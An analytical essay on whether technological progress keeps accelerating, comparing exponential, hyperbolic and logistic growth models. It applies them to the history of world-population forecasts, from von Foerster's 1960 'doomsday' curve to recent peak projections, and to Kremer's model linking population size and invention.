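# The Singularity Hypothesis: Does Technological Progress Keep Accelerating, or Accelerate and Then Slow?

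## What the Singularity hypothesis says and how growth curves differ

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes so fast that human life becomes unrecognisable to the people who lived before it. The Singularity hypothesis is that this period will come within a foreseeable time, because technological change is accelerating and will continue to do so. Supporters base this claim on long historical series of world population, world output and machine performance, and on dated lists of turning points. Those who hold the rival view accept that change sped up in the past, but expect the pace to level off, or to peak and then fall.

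People on both sides use "accelerating" to mean different things. Some mean that each year adds more than the year before. Others make the much stronger claim that the percentage growth rate is itself rising.

### Where the idea comes from

The word "singularity" in this sense goes back to a conversation between two mathematicians, Ulam and von Neumann. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend, Ulam (1958) recalled that they had discussed the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live, which gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as before. Ulam gave the idea one sentence in a long memoir, and he included no date for the event, no mechanism and no measurement. He did not make clear which of them used the word, though later writers credit von Neumann.

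Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, proposed a mechanism. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that people would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but they did not.

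Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected the term "singularity" to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to produce such intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from computers, networks, close links between computers and their users, or biology. Once it drove progress, progress would be much faster and would include the creation of still greater intelligence in even less time. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intellect the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he wrote, the world would merely get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

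Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, proposed a law of ordinary progress. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that evolution, first biological and then technological, uses the methods produced at one stage to create the next, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. He adds a second feedback: as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, so the rate of exponential growth also rises. Any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually exhausts its potential, and another replaces it. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil (2004) describes this process as a cascade of S-curves, each of which levels off while their sum keeps growing exponentially. His evidence includes computing hardware and a chart of turning points since the origin of life.

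### Nine meanings of one word

With so many hands on it, the term acquired what Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, calls an unfortunately large number of meanings. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, counted nine. Five of them bear directly on the dispute about acceleration and slowing:

- Accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it. This is Kurzweil's meaning.
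- Intelligence explosion: smarter systems improve themselves and so become smarter still. This is Good's.
- Prediction horizon: rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to foresee. Sandberg credits this one to Vinge.
- Infinite progress: the rate of progress in some domain reaches infinity in a finite time. Sandberg finds that few people, if any, consider this plausible.
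- Inflection point: technology or the economy follows an S-curve, and the Singularity is the moment at which acceleration turns into deceleration. The forecaster Theodore Modis uses the word in this way.

The other four are technology that speeds up its own improvement, the mere arrival of superintelligence, a shift to a new form of organisation (such as machines succeeding humanity), and a crisis caused by growing complexity.

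So "singularity" can mean either endless acceleration or the moment when acceleration ends. An event can also fit one meaning of the word but not another. Sandberg describes a machine intelligence that starts far below the human level, improves by the same amount every year, and eventually becomes superintelligent without any acceleration. In Vinge's glut of riches, progress is fast but no superhuman mind appears.

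Sandberg judges that data on past rates of change can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, because neither has to grow out of a process already under way. A chart of world output, however steep, is evidence about accelerating change and the inflection point, but it has little bearing on Good's argument. Vinge is harder to place because he uses Good's mechanism but based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

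### Level, increment and growth rate

Any measurable quantity X, such as population, output, or calculations per second per dollar, has a level, an increment, and a growth rate. The level is the amount at a given moment. The increment is the amount added in a year, in X's own units (dX/dt in calculus notation). The growth rate is the increment divided by the level, expressed as a percentage per year. A population of 8 billion that adds 80 million people a year has a growth rate of 1%. The same increment is a growth rate of 2% for a population of 4 billion.

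For small growth rates, the doubling time in years is about 70 divided by the annual percentage, so something growing 1% a year doubles in roughly 70 years.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant growth rate g:

dX/dt = gX, with the solution X(t) = X₀e^(gt)

In exponential growth, increments rise in proportion to the level, so the doubling time stays constant. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec offers a simple reason why technology might grow this way. He assumes that every addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor, and that a constant number of people add knowledge at a steady pace. Speed then grows exponentially while knowledge grows linearly, so whether progress is accelerating depends on which of the two is measured.

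In hyperbolic growth the growth rate rises in proportion to the level:

dX/dt = X²/C, with the solution X(t) = C/(T − t)

When the level doubles, the growth rate doubles too. Each doubling takes half of the time that remains before the date T, so it takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings happen before T, so the formula has a finite-time singularity there. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population in 1960 and found a T in 2026.

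Logistic growth has a ceiling K:

dX/dt = r(K − X)X, with the solution X(t) = K/(1 + e^(−rK(t − m)))

Here m is the date of the inflection point, when X reaches half the ceiling K. While X is much smaller than K, K − X is almost equal to K, so the curve is almost exponential. Growth later slows as X approaches K.

All three curves in the table start at a level of 1 with a growth rate of 1% a year, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 10.

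| Rise in level | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 69 years | 50 years | 73 years |
| 2 to 4 | 69 years | 25 years | 88 years |
| 4 to 8 | 69 years | 12.5 years | 161 years |
| 8 to 16 | 69 years | 6.25 years | never |

The hyperbola becomes infinite in year 100. In that year the exponential, which has no ceiling, reaches 2.7, and the logistic, which has one, reaches 2.5. Errors in a historical series could easily hide a gap that small, so the two curves are hard to tell apart early on.

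### Why a logistic cannot explain rising growth rates

The logistic's growth rate is r(K − X), which falls from the start because X always increases. But the increment, r(K − X)X, rises at first and peaks when X is half of K.

In the example, the growth rate drops from 1% at level 1 to 0.56% at level 5, the inflection point, while the yearly increment rises from 0.010 to 0.028. This takes almost two centuries. Throughout that time, progress is accelerating if measured by yearly increments but slowing if measured by growth rate.

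So if a series really shows growth rates that rose for a long time, no single logistic describes it, whatever its ceiling. A forecaster who accepts the past acceleration and still expects an S-curve needs a more complex model. He can apply the logistic to the growth rate itself, so that the rate climbs and then levels off, or he can chain many logistics together, as Kurzweil does. But a chain of S-curves is compatible with almost any overall path. If new methods arrive on time and each improves faster than the last, the overall growth rate rises, and if they arrive late or add little, it falls. Kurzweil's chain shows how growth could outlast any one method, but his critics dispute whether new methods will keep coming fast enough.

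### How to recognise each curve

On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, an exponential is a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. On the same scale, a hyperbola curves upwards and a logistic levels off.

A hyperbola becomes a straight line when 1/X is plotted against time. Since 1/X = (T − t)/C, the line slopes down and reaches zero at time T. An exponential on the same plot curves towards zero but never reaches it.

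A logistic curve also becomes a straight line when the logarithm of X/(K − X) is plotted against time, but this requires knowing K, which data from the early part of the curve hardly constrain. Plotting the growth rate against the level is a more neutral check because it doesn't require guessing T or K. An exponential gives a flat line, a hyperbola gives a rising line through the origin, and a logistic gives a line that falls to zero at the ceiling. However, growth rates computed from rough historical estimates fluctuate a lot.

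Kurzweil writes that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate, and the first 100 of those years will take only 25 calendar years. Counting decade by decade gives these figures, with 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second and 80 in the third. (Smooth doubling gives about 14,800 years of progress for the century, and the first 100 take 30 calendar years.) If "rate" here means the yearly increment, then doubling it every decade produces an ordinary exponential with a constant growth rate of about 7% a year, so even the 20,000-year figure does not require the growth rate to rise.

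His second claim does require one. Kurzweil plotted the speed per constant dollar of 49 calculating machines and computers on a logarithmic scale. Plain exponential growth would have given a straight line, but the plot curved upward, which means growth was superexponential. Speed per constant dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 (26% growth a year), every two years until 1966 (41%), and every year by the time he wrote (100%).

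### Faster than exponential, with or without a singularity

A curve can bend upward on a logarithmic scale without being a hyperbola. Kurzweil's own model grows faster than an exponential but slower than a hyperbola. In it, computer power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge increases at a rate proportional to computer power times the resources that people spend on computing. If those resources independently grow exponentially, knowledge follows an exponential of an exponential. (The formula in the 2001 essay does not quite match this, because its growth rate rises only linearly. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, has the correct solution.) The growth rate in this model rises without limit but is finite at every date. Kurzweil says explicitly that his Singularity only looks like a vertical wall from today's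 perspective, and he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine, given finite matter and energy.

The in-between position is delicate, however. Sandberg asks why the resources for computing should grow at a steady exponential rate regardless of what happens to knowledge. If better technology enriches the economy that pays for the computers, the feedback gets stronger and the model behaves like

dX/dt = gX^φ

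with φ above 1, and every such equation has a finite-time singularity. How far above 1 matters mainly for the date. In the solution that Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, worked out, a curve that starts at 1% a year blows up after 100 years if φ is 2, and after 1,000 years if φ is 1.1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) maps the border more closely. Growth in proportion to X log X is superexponential and never reaches infinity, but if one raises the logarithm to any power above 1, the singularity is back. No historical series is good enough to settle a difference that small.

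The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, whose work Sandberg discusses, rejected values of φ above 1 because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg thinks this asks too much of a model, which need not hold for all time. A singularity in the model means that some factor outside the equation must take over before that point, much as singularities in theories of gravity mark the limits of those theories. This seems right, and it answers the objection that the hypothesis must be false because nothing real becomes infinite.

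But the same reply weakens the hypothesis on another point. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* allows that hyperbolic growth may be the early part of an S-curve, a good description over a wide range of levels until the process nears some upper bound. If so, even a hyperbola that fits the past very well cannot show how the process behaves close to T, which is the period the Singularity hypothesis is about.

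### Four futures, and what "deceleration" can mean

Suppose that growth rates did rise over the past few centuries. The growth rate can then do one of four things.

1. It keeps rising. Doubling times go on shrinking, as they do under a hyperbola or under Kurzweil's double exponential. This is the Singularity hypothesis in the sense of accelerating change.
2. It levels off. Growth becomes exponential and doubling times stop shrinking. Change remains large: at a steady 2% a year, a quantity multiplies about sevenfold in a century.
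3. It peaks and falls, while the level still rises. Every year sets a new record, by a smaller and smaller percentage. Vinge described such a world as his own alternative to the Singularity: engineers fail to automate the design work, the hardware curves level off, and people are left with very powerful machines that they cannot push further. He thought it would look like a golden age, and also be an end of progress.
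4. The level itself peaks, and the growth rate drops below zero. Populations and economies can shrink in this way. Knowledge can too, though only if people lose what they knew.

Writers use "deceleration" for any of the last three. The word fits the second poorly, because the speed of progress there holds steady. In the third future it is ambiguous, because the growth rate starts to fall before the increments do, and in a logistic curve long before. Modis's inflection point marks when the increments start to shrink. In the example above, the growth rate had already lost 44% of its starting value by then. Growth by equal increments, such as the same number of new patents every year, is steady when measured by the number added but slows continuously when measured as a percentage.

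A fall in a growth rate from 2% to 1% is therefore evidence against the first future while it lasts, but it doesn't show whether the world is approaching a ceiling or about to shrink. The rate might also recover, for instance if machines took over much of the work of research. None of the three curves allows for such a recovery, because the growth rate stays constant in the exponential, always rises in the hyperbola and always falls in the logistic.

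## World population: a predicted singularity and the slowdown that came instead

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data that reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. On that day, the world had a little over 8 billion people. The population was still growing, but by less than 1% a year, and the growth rate had been falling for about half a century.

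### The 1960 equation

All three authors worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. They began by questioning the logistic curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well. Crowding makes such creatures compete, so their growth rate falls as their numbers rise. But people communicate, the authors argued, and can form coalitions until humanity acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition may be a more effective one, in which case the growth rate rises with the population. (Economists later put a similar idea in terms of the number of inventors.)

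They made the growth rate proportional to a power of the population N:

growth rate = a₀N^(1/k), with the solution N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

If k is exactly 1, this is the plain hyperbola. To find the constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ almost to their own day, and left out figures that seemed to be copied from one another. They then used least squares, which picks the constants that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The results were:

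- t₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.50 years
- K = 179 billion, give or take 14 billion
- k = 0.990, give or take 0.009

So the best-fitting curve was almost exactly a hyperbola, and the estimates typically lay about 7% away from it.

The 5.5-year margin measures how precisely the 24 data points fix the date, assuming that the formula is correct and continues to hold. It doesn't include the chance that people would stop behaving as the formula requires, as they later did.

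The early data are also weak. The formula gives 95 million people for the year 0, but *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001), which used later United Nations figures, starts from about 300 million. Nobody counted the world's population in antiquity, and Johansen and Sornette warn that the figures for past centuries all come from some kind of statistical model, so a smooth curve fitted to them may partly reflect smoothing by earlier scholars.

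### What they meant seriously

The exact day was a joke. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) points out that it was von Foerster's birthday. The fitted value of 2026.87 does fall in mid-November, but an error of five years either way is too large to predict a specific day.

Von Foerster and colleagues included other jokes in the paper. They ran the curve backwards and found a solitary "Adam" living 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also told readers that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve, because technology had always kept up with population growth, but would be squeezed to death.

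The authors were serious about the pattern itself. Growth rates had risen with population, whereas the logistic model predicts that they fall as population grows. They were also serious about birth control. They didn't expect famine to stop the growth, so they thought society would have to stop it deliberately, with a control mechanism they called a "peoplo-stat". It would keep births equal to deaths, which in 1960 meant cutting the birth rate by about half and reducing the average family to slightly more than two children.

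*Mathematical Modeling of Biological and Social Phases of Big History* generously interprets the real message of the 1960 paper as being that the old pattern of growth was about to end, and it is right that nobody expected an infinite population. But von Foerster and colleagues gave no sign of knowing that the end was close. They wrote that technology would keep pace for at least three more generations, and they thought people would have to bring about the end of growth themselves.

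### The formula against the record

The formula gives a population of 2.79 billion for 1960. That year was 66.87 years before t₀, 66.87 to the power 0.99 is 64.1, and 179 billion divided by 64.1 is 2.79 billion. The same calculation gives 6.88 billion for 2000 and 26.6 billion for 2020.

Johansen and Sornette list the years in which the population passed each billion, which provides several more points of comparison.

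| Year | 1960 formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.52 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.66 | 5.0 |
| 1999 | 6.64 | 6.0 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | about 7.9 |

For three decades the world had more people than the "doomsday" curve predicted. In 1974 the population was 14% higher than predicted. The curve overtook the actual population in about 1993 and then quickly rose far above it.

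The Slate Star Codex Abridged blog post *1960* dates the population's departure from its hyperbolic path to 1961, but growth did not fall behind the hyperbolic formula until the 1970s. Between 1960 and 1974 the population grew by 2.1% a year, compared with 1.7% in the formula. Between 1974 and 1987 it grew by 1.7% a year, compared with 2.2% in the formula. Because the population had built up a lead over the curve, its level did not fall below the curve until the 1990s, about thirty years after the post's date.

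Population growth had to fall below the formula's predictions eventually. By 2023 the formula required growth of 26% a year, or roughly one baby a year for every woman of childbearing age. But growth began to slow long before it came near such a biological limit.

### Why the pattern broke

Population growth slowed because women had fewer children. The average number of births per woman was four in the mid-1970s and is now about 2.2, according to the demographer Frank Swiaczny in Rhein-Zeitung's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*, a news report from July 2026. IISD's *Global population to peak this century*, a summary of United Nations figures, gives averages of 3.3 in 1990 and 2.3 in 2024. More than half of all countries are now below 2.1, roughly the number at which each generation replaces itself when few children die.

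Demographers call the whole process the demographic transition. Death rates fall first, thanks to better food, clean water and medicine. Births remain high for some decades, so the population grows very fast. Then births fall too. Parents who expect their children to survive need fewer of them, and children in cities cost more and earn less than children on farms. Women with schooling and paid work tend to start families later, and contraception makes it easier to stop having children. Demographers still argue about how much each cause contributes.

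The transition explains why the 1960 equation fit the earlier data and why it later failed. Leaving migration aside, a population's growth rate is its birth rate minus its death rate. Von Foerster and colleagues treated the growth rate as a reflection of living standards, which worked while better living standards mainly prevented deaths. Once most children survived, there were fewer deaths left to prevent, and prosperity began to go together with smaller families, so the relation between living standards and population growth reversed.

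A logistic curve would have been right about the slowdown but misleading about its cause. The usual explanation for logistic growth is that it slows because food or space runs short, but human fertility fell early and far in rich countries, where food was plentiful. A fall in births alone also doesn't show that technology is advancing more slowly, since medicine and contraception contributed to it.

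The average family is now close to the size that the 1960 paper recommended, yet the population keeps growing. Swiaczny explains that the large generations born when fertility was higher are now having children, so there are many births even if each woman has only two. People also live longer. Births will start to fall substantially when the number of potential mothers falls.

### Three peaks, more than a century apart

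"Population growth has peaked" can mean several things. The three possible peaks are far apart:

| Quantity | Year of peak | Value at peak |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | about 1970 | 2.1% a year |
| Increment | about 1990 | roughly 90 million people a year |
| Population | mid-2080s (projected) | about 10.3 billion |

The first row is from Johansen and Sornette, who used data published in 1998. Later revisions of the United Nations series move that peak back into the 1960s. The number of people added each year kept rising for another two decades because the population grew faster than the growth rate fell. It dipped after 1990, came close to its old high in the early 2010s, and is now about 70 million.

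The last row is a projection. The United Nations' *UN projects world population to peak within this century* (2024) shows the population rising from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falling to 10.2 billion by 2100. The full report, *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), puts the chance of a peak within this century at 80%, up from about 30% ten years earlier.

Since the 1970s, world population growth has looked more like a logistic curve than a hyperbola. If the 1990 population of about 5.3 billion was half of a logistic's ceiling, the ceiling would be about 10.6 billion, close to the UN figure. The agreement may be luck, because a logistic doesn't fit the centuries before 1970 or a population that shrinks after its peak.

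### A singularity as a change of regime

Johansen and Sornette returned to the hyperbola in 2001, when the slowdown was well under way. They used population figures from the year 0 to 1998 and let the power in the formula vary.

At first the data hardly constrained the date. Curves with the singularity fixed at 2030, 2040 and 2050 all captured the acceleration to some degree, and when the two authors left the date free, they got 2078. To narrow the range, they added a wave to the curve, with swings that come closer together as the singularity approaches. Physicists have found such waves in the fracture of materials, and the authors had reported them in share prices before crashes. The best fit with the wave gave 2056 and the second best gave 2079. They then repeated the fit with points removed from either end of the series or a new one added, and got 2052, give or take 10 years.

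The wave cut the typical error by a factor of about four, which they considered strong support. But it also added three adjustable constants to fit a series with few points, so the closer fit is less impressive than it sounds. In the stability test, seven of the eight versions of the data gave consistent dates, but the version that stopped in 1970 did not. The agreement therefore depends on including years in which growth was already slowing. Fitting a hyperbola to a slowdown moves its singularity later, which probably partly explains why their date is 26 years after von Foerster's.

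They also fitted a more elaborate curve to the Dow Jones share index, which put the turning point in 2053. They treated the match with the population date as evidence that population and the economy were heading for the same turning point. But they had discarded most of the candidate fits to the index because the constants fell outside the ranges they considered reasonable.

They thought a singularity in a fitted curve marked an approaching change of regime, not an infinite population in 2052. They compared it to the point at which a material changes from one phase to another. In real systems, friction and finite size prevent the curve from reaching infinity. Their example is a coin spinning on a table, which spins faster and faster until air drag and contact with the surface abruptly stop it. On this view, the peak in the growth rate around 1970 was a sign that humanity had already entered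 the transition. The peak came 80 years before the predicted date, but that is only 4% of the two thousand years they studied.

They described several scenarios that could follow, including a severe recession on a damaged planet, a society that values knowledge over material goods, and a move into space that starts a new acceleration towards another singularity centuries later.

This interpretation makes the theory hard to refute, because faster growth before 2052 would have confirmed the approach of a singularity, while slower growth counts as the rounding-off. If the change of regime began in 1970 and may take most of a century, it is also unclear what the theory predicts for 2052 itself.

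### Yakovenko's peak in 2030

The physicist Victor Yakovenko went further and predicted that the population would peak. He used estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that no single hyperbola fits them all.

From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, he finds roughly exponential growth of 0.036% a year, so slow that the population took about 2,800 years to multiply by 2.7. Growth then became gradually faster than exponential, but on a path that would have left the world with only 0.8 billion people today. Around 1700 the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled, and from then until 2000 the population followed a hyperbola with its singularity in 2030.

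(The abstract gives the early growth time as 2,080 years, and Yakovenko, in *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeats that number in his copy of the published journal abstract. Only 2,800 agrees with the other constants in the body of the paper, so 2,080 is probably a slip in which two digits changed places.)

He attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Between 1700 and 2000, carbon dioxide in the air rose almost linearly with world population. This is consistent with his explanation but doesn't establish that burning fuel caused the population growth, since many other things also rose steeply in that period.

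After 2000 the population fell behind the hyperbola. To follow it, Yakovenko rounded off the singularity with a formula that in its simplest form is

N = 263 billion/√((2030 − t)² + 32²)

Long before 2030, the 32 makes almost no difference and the formula is a hyperbola. Near 2030, it keeps the denominator from reaching zero, so the curve peaks at 8.23 billion people. On the hyperbola, the population takes less and less time to grow substantially. He justifies rounding off the curve by arguing that this growth time cannot fall far below a human lifetime. In his fit, the shortest growth time is 64 years.

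Such an argument might explain why the acceleration had to stop, but it doesn't show that the population must then decline. In the 1990s the physicist Sergei Kapitza rounded off the same kind of hyperbola so that the increment peaks and the population levels off for good. Yakovenko objects, reasonably, that the increment peaked too early for Kapitza's curve to fit a singularity in 2030. Yakovenko's own curve has a similar problem, because it puts the fastest percentage growth in 1998, at about 1.6% a year, whereas the real growth rate peaked around 1970 at 2.1%. The curve still passes close to the population figures because a total built up over centuries changes little when growth is half a percentage point off for a few decades, but predicting a peak requires getting the growth rate right.

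The formula is also symmetrical around 2030, so it has the population falling as fast as it rose, to 5.82 billion by 2062, a net loss of about 75 million people a year. None of his data come from a period of worldwide decline. The symmetry comes from the square root he chose.

The predicted date depends on the details of the fit. An abstract on a University of Maryland website, apparently for an earlier talk on the same work, uses data up to 2022 and puts the singularity in 2026.

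By mid-2026 the UN estimate in Rhein-Zeitung was 8.3 billion, already above Yakovenko's maximum. He used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower, and warned that the fit might not apply to UN data. But the difference between the two datasets is small compared with the growth still to come. His curve adds only about 30 million people in 2026, less than half the actual number.

### Can a curve without births and deaths date a peak?

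World population peaks when births equal deaths. There are now roughly 130 million births and 60 million deaths a year, so for a peak in 2030, births would have to halve or deaths double within four years. Short of a catastrophe, this will not happen, because the women who will have most of those children are already alive and demographers know roughly how many there are.

UN demographers start with the number of men and women at each age, then apply assumed rates of birth, death and migration to project the population forward. A curve fitted to the total leaves out the age structure, so it does not distinguish a population full of young adults from an old one of the same size.

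Johansen and Sornette defend the use of totals by arguing that adding up all the cracking noises in a strained material is a better way to predict when it will break than studying each crack in detail. A curve fitted to world population totals did draw attention to the long rise in growth rates. But knowing that growth cannot accelerate forever does not tell us when it will turn negative, and recent curve fits give very different dates. Bradshaw (2026) fitted an ecological model, in which growth slows as numbers rise, to the period of slowing growth and got a maximum of 11.7 to 12.4 billion people between 2067 and 2076. Yakovenko's peak is about four decades earlier and at least 3 billion lower.

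| Forecast | Basis | Peak population | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yakovenko | Hyperbola with a rounded top | 8.23 billion | 2030 |
| Bradshaw | Ecological growth model | 11.7 to 12.4 billion | 2067 to 2076 |
| United Nations | Births and deaths by age | about 10.3 billion | mid-2080s |

The UN projection in the table comes from the 2024 edition, which the UN Population Division still listed as current in October 2026. Yakovenko allows that the peak could come a decade or two after 2030 and says such a delay would be tiny on the scale of human history. That is true, but the UN's projected peak in the mid-2080s would come more than fifty years after 2030.

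The UN's revisions give Yakovenko a better argument. According to the data site Voronoi, the 2019 edition had the population still growing in 2100, at 10.9 billion. The 2022 edition put the peak in 2086 and the 2024 edition put it in 2084, each projecting a smaller population than the last. Yakovenko expects further revisions in the same direction. Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) suggests that the peak could come by 2053, at 8.9 billion, if fertility falls faster.

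The UN's date could therefore be wrong by decades as well. Its figures for the next ten or twenty years are fairly reliable because most of the people who will be alive then have already been born. Later figures depend increasingly on how many children women choose to have, including women not yet born. A demographer can at least change the assumed number of children per woman and see how far the peak moves.

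## Why more people might mean faster progress

Von Foerster and colleagues justified their hyperbola with little more than the remark that people can cooperate. The economist Michael Kremer later gave it an economic mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He argued that more people make more inventions, and that more inventions make it possible to feed more people. If he is right, the fall in births matters for technology too, because it breaks the loop that made both technology and population accelerate.

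### Three premises

Kremer's argument starts from the fact that everyone can use an idea at once, a property economists call nonrivalry. A loaf of bread feeds one family, but any number of bakers can use a better baking method. Inventing that method takes the same work whether a village or a continent uses it.

He then assumes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many others there are, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. Because ideas are nonrival, everyone benefits from every invention.

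The last premise, from Thomas Malthus, is that before modern times better technology produced more people instead of richer people. When harvests improved, the population grew until income per head fell back to the level at which births matched deaths. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, notes that living standards seem to have risen very little for thousands of years, although technology improved and the population grew enormously. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested the premise across countries and found that between the years 1 and 1500, those with better technology and more productive land had denser populations but not noticeably higher incomes.

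The argument applies to groups of people who share technology, which today means the whole world. It does not imply that populous countries are richer or more inventive. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but was rich because it could use other countries' inventions.

### From the premises to a hyperbola

Let A be the level of technology and L the population. Kremer holds the amount of land fixed and writes output as

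Y = A·L^α, with α between 0 and 1

Since α is below 1, each additional worker on the same land adds less output than the one before. Output per person is A·L^(α − 1). If the population adjusts until output per person returns to its old level, L rises in proportion to A^(1/(1 − α)). Kremer suggests that α is about two thirds, which makes the exponent 3. Technology that doubles the output of the same land and workers then supports eight times as many people.

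The growth rate of the population is therefore the growth rate of technology divided by 1 − α. In the simplest version of the model, technology grows at the rate cL, where c measures how inventive each person is. Putting the two together gives

growth rate of population = cL/(1 − α)

This is the plain hyperbola. (Sandberg summarises the model with different exponents, because in his version technology multiplies only labour and α describes the role of land. His version also gives a hyperbola.)

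### When the loop produces a singularity

The simplest version assumes that a given number of people always raise technology by the same percentage, however advanced it already is. Kremer also considers a more general equation, which he takes from the economist Charles Jones. In the notation used here it is

A' = c·A^φ·L^λ, with L = A^θ

A' is the yearly increase in technology. The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects new invention. It is positive if old ideas help people find new ones, and negative if earlier inventors have already taken the easy ideas, leaving harder ones. The exponent λ is below 1 if inventors often duplicate each other's work, and above 1 if contact with more colleagues makes each of them more productive. The exponent θ shows how strongly the population responds to technology, and in Kremer's model it equals 1/(1 − α).

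Substituting the second equation into the first gives

A' = c·A^(φ + λθ)

The loop therefore has a finite-time singularity only if φ + λθ > 1. If the sum equals 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, the growth rate falls.

In Kremer's simplest case, φ and λ are both 1 and θ is 3, so the sum φ + λθ is 4. If φ is 0.5, the sum is still 3.5. A growing population could therefore more than make up for new ideas becoming steadily harder to find. With λ and θ unchanged, φ would have to fall to −2 before the singularity disappeared.

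### What happens when people stop having more children

Kremer shows that once technology improves faster than the population can grow, income per head starts to rise. He assumes, as the historical record suggests, that people have fewer children once they are rich enough. In his model, accelerating technological progress therefore eventually causes the demographic transition. The model accounts for both the long rise in population growth and its later fall, though the fall was already visible when he built it.

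After the transition, better technology no longer means more people, so L = A^θ no longer applies. Suppose that the population grows at a steady rate n for reasons of its own. The growth rate of technology is

A'/A = c·L^λ/A^(1 − φ)

With φ below 1, technology's growth rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which happens when technology grows at λn/(1 − φ). Growth slows if it starts above this rate and speeds up if it starts below it.

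With φ = 0.5 and λ = 1, the formula gives a technology growth rate of 2n, so if the population grows by 1% a year, technology grows by 2%. After about 70 years, the population has doubled and technology has quadrupled. Keeping technology growing at 2% a year then takes twice as many inventors, which the doubled population provides.

The table starts from this steady state, with technology at a level of 1 and growing by 2% a year. In the second and third rows, population growth suddenly changes.

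| Population | Technology after 100 years | Its growth rate then | Technology after 200 years | Its growth rate then | Long-run limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 1% a year | 7.4 | 2% | 55 | 2% | none |
| Stays constant | 4 | 1% | 9 | 0.67% | none |
| Shrinks 1% a year | 2.7 | 0.45% | 3.5 | 0.15% | 4 |

Under the same idea equation, technology's growth rate therefore rises while technology determines the size of the population, levels off while the population grows steadily, and falls once the population stops growing. Even then, technology advances by a larger amount each year.

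These changes take a long time. In the example, if population growth settles at a slightly lower rate near 1% a year, technology's growth rate takes about 70 years to move halfway to its new level, so a slowdown in population growth that began around 1970 may not have had its full effect yet. A rising share of people working in research can also sustain the number of inventors for a while, but that share cannot exceed 100%.

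The plateau depends on φ being below 1. If φ were exactly 1, a constant population would produce steady exponential progress forever, and a growing population would keep accelerating it. Jones objected to this value because productivity growth was constant or falling in the decades after the Second World War, while the population rose. Kremer also found φ below 1 plausible, and estimated φ = 0.4 and λ = 1.2 from the ancient population record and modern growth rates. But he did not rule out φ = 1, since temporary causes or bad measurement might explain the post-war record.

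### Population growth against population size

Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. He divided this period into 37 intervals and compared the population growth rate in each with the population at its start. Growth was about half a percentage point faster for every additional billion people, and a straight line fitted to the data passed almost exactly through zero, as the simplest model requires. Population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% when he gave longer intervals more weight.

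The same line gives about 0.85% for 1900, when the actual rate was 0.83%. For today's 8.3 billion people it gives more than 4% a year, against an actual rate below 1%.

The 92% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because population and its growth rate both rose over most of history and would correlate even if population size had no effect on invention. Kremer replies that few other quantities follow the same pattern, since the growth rate kept increasing. The calendar year, for example, explains almost none of the variation in growth. But he concedes that an exponential function of the year can do as well as population if its constant is chosen to fit.

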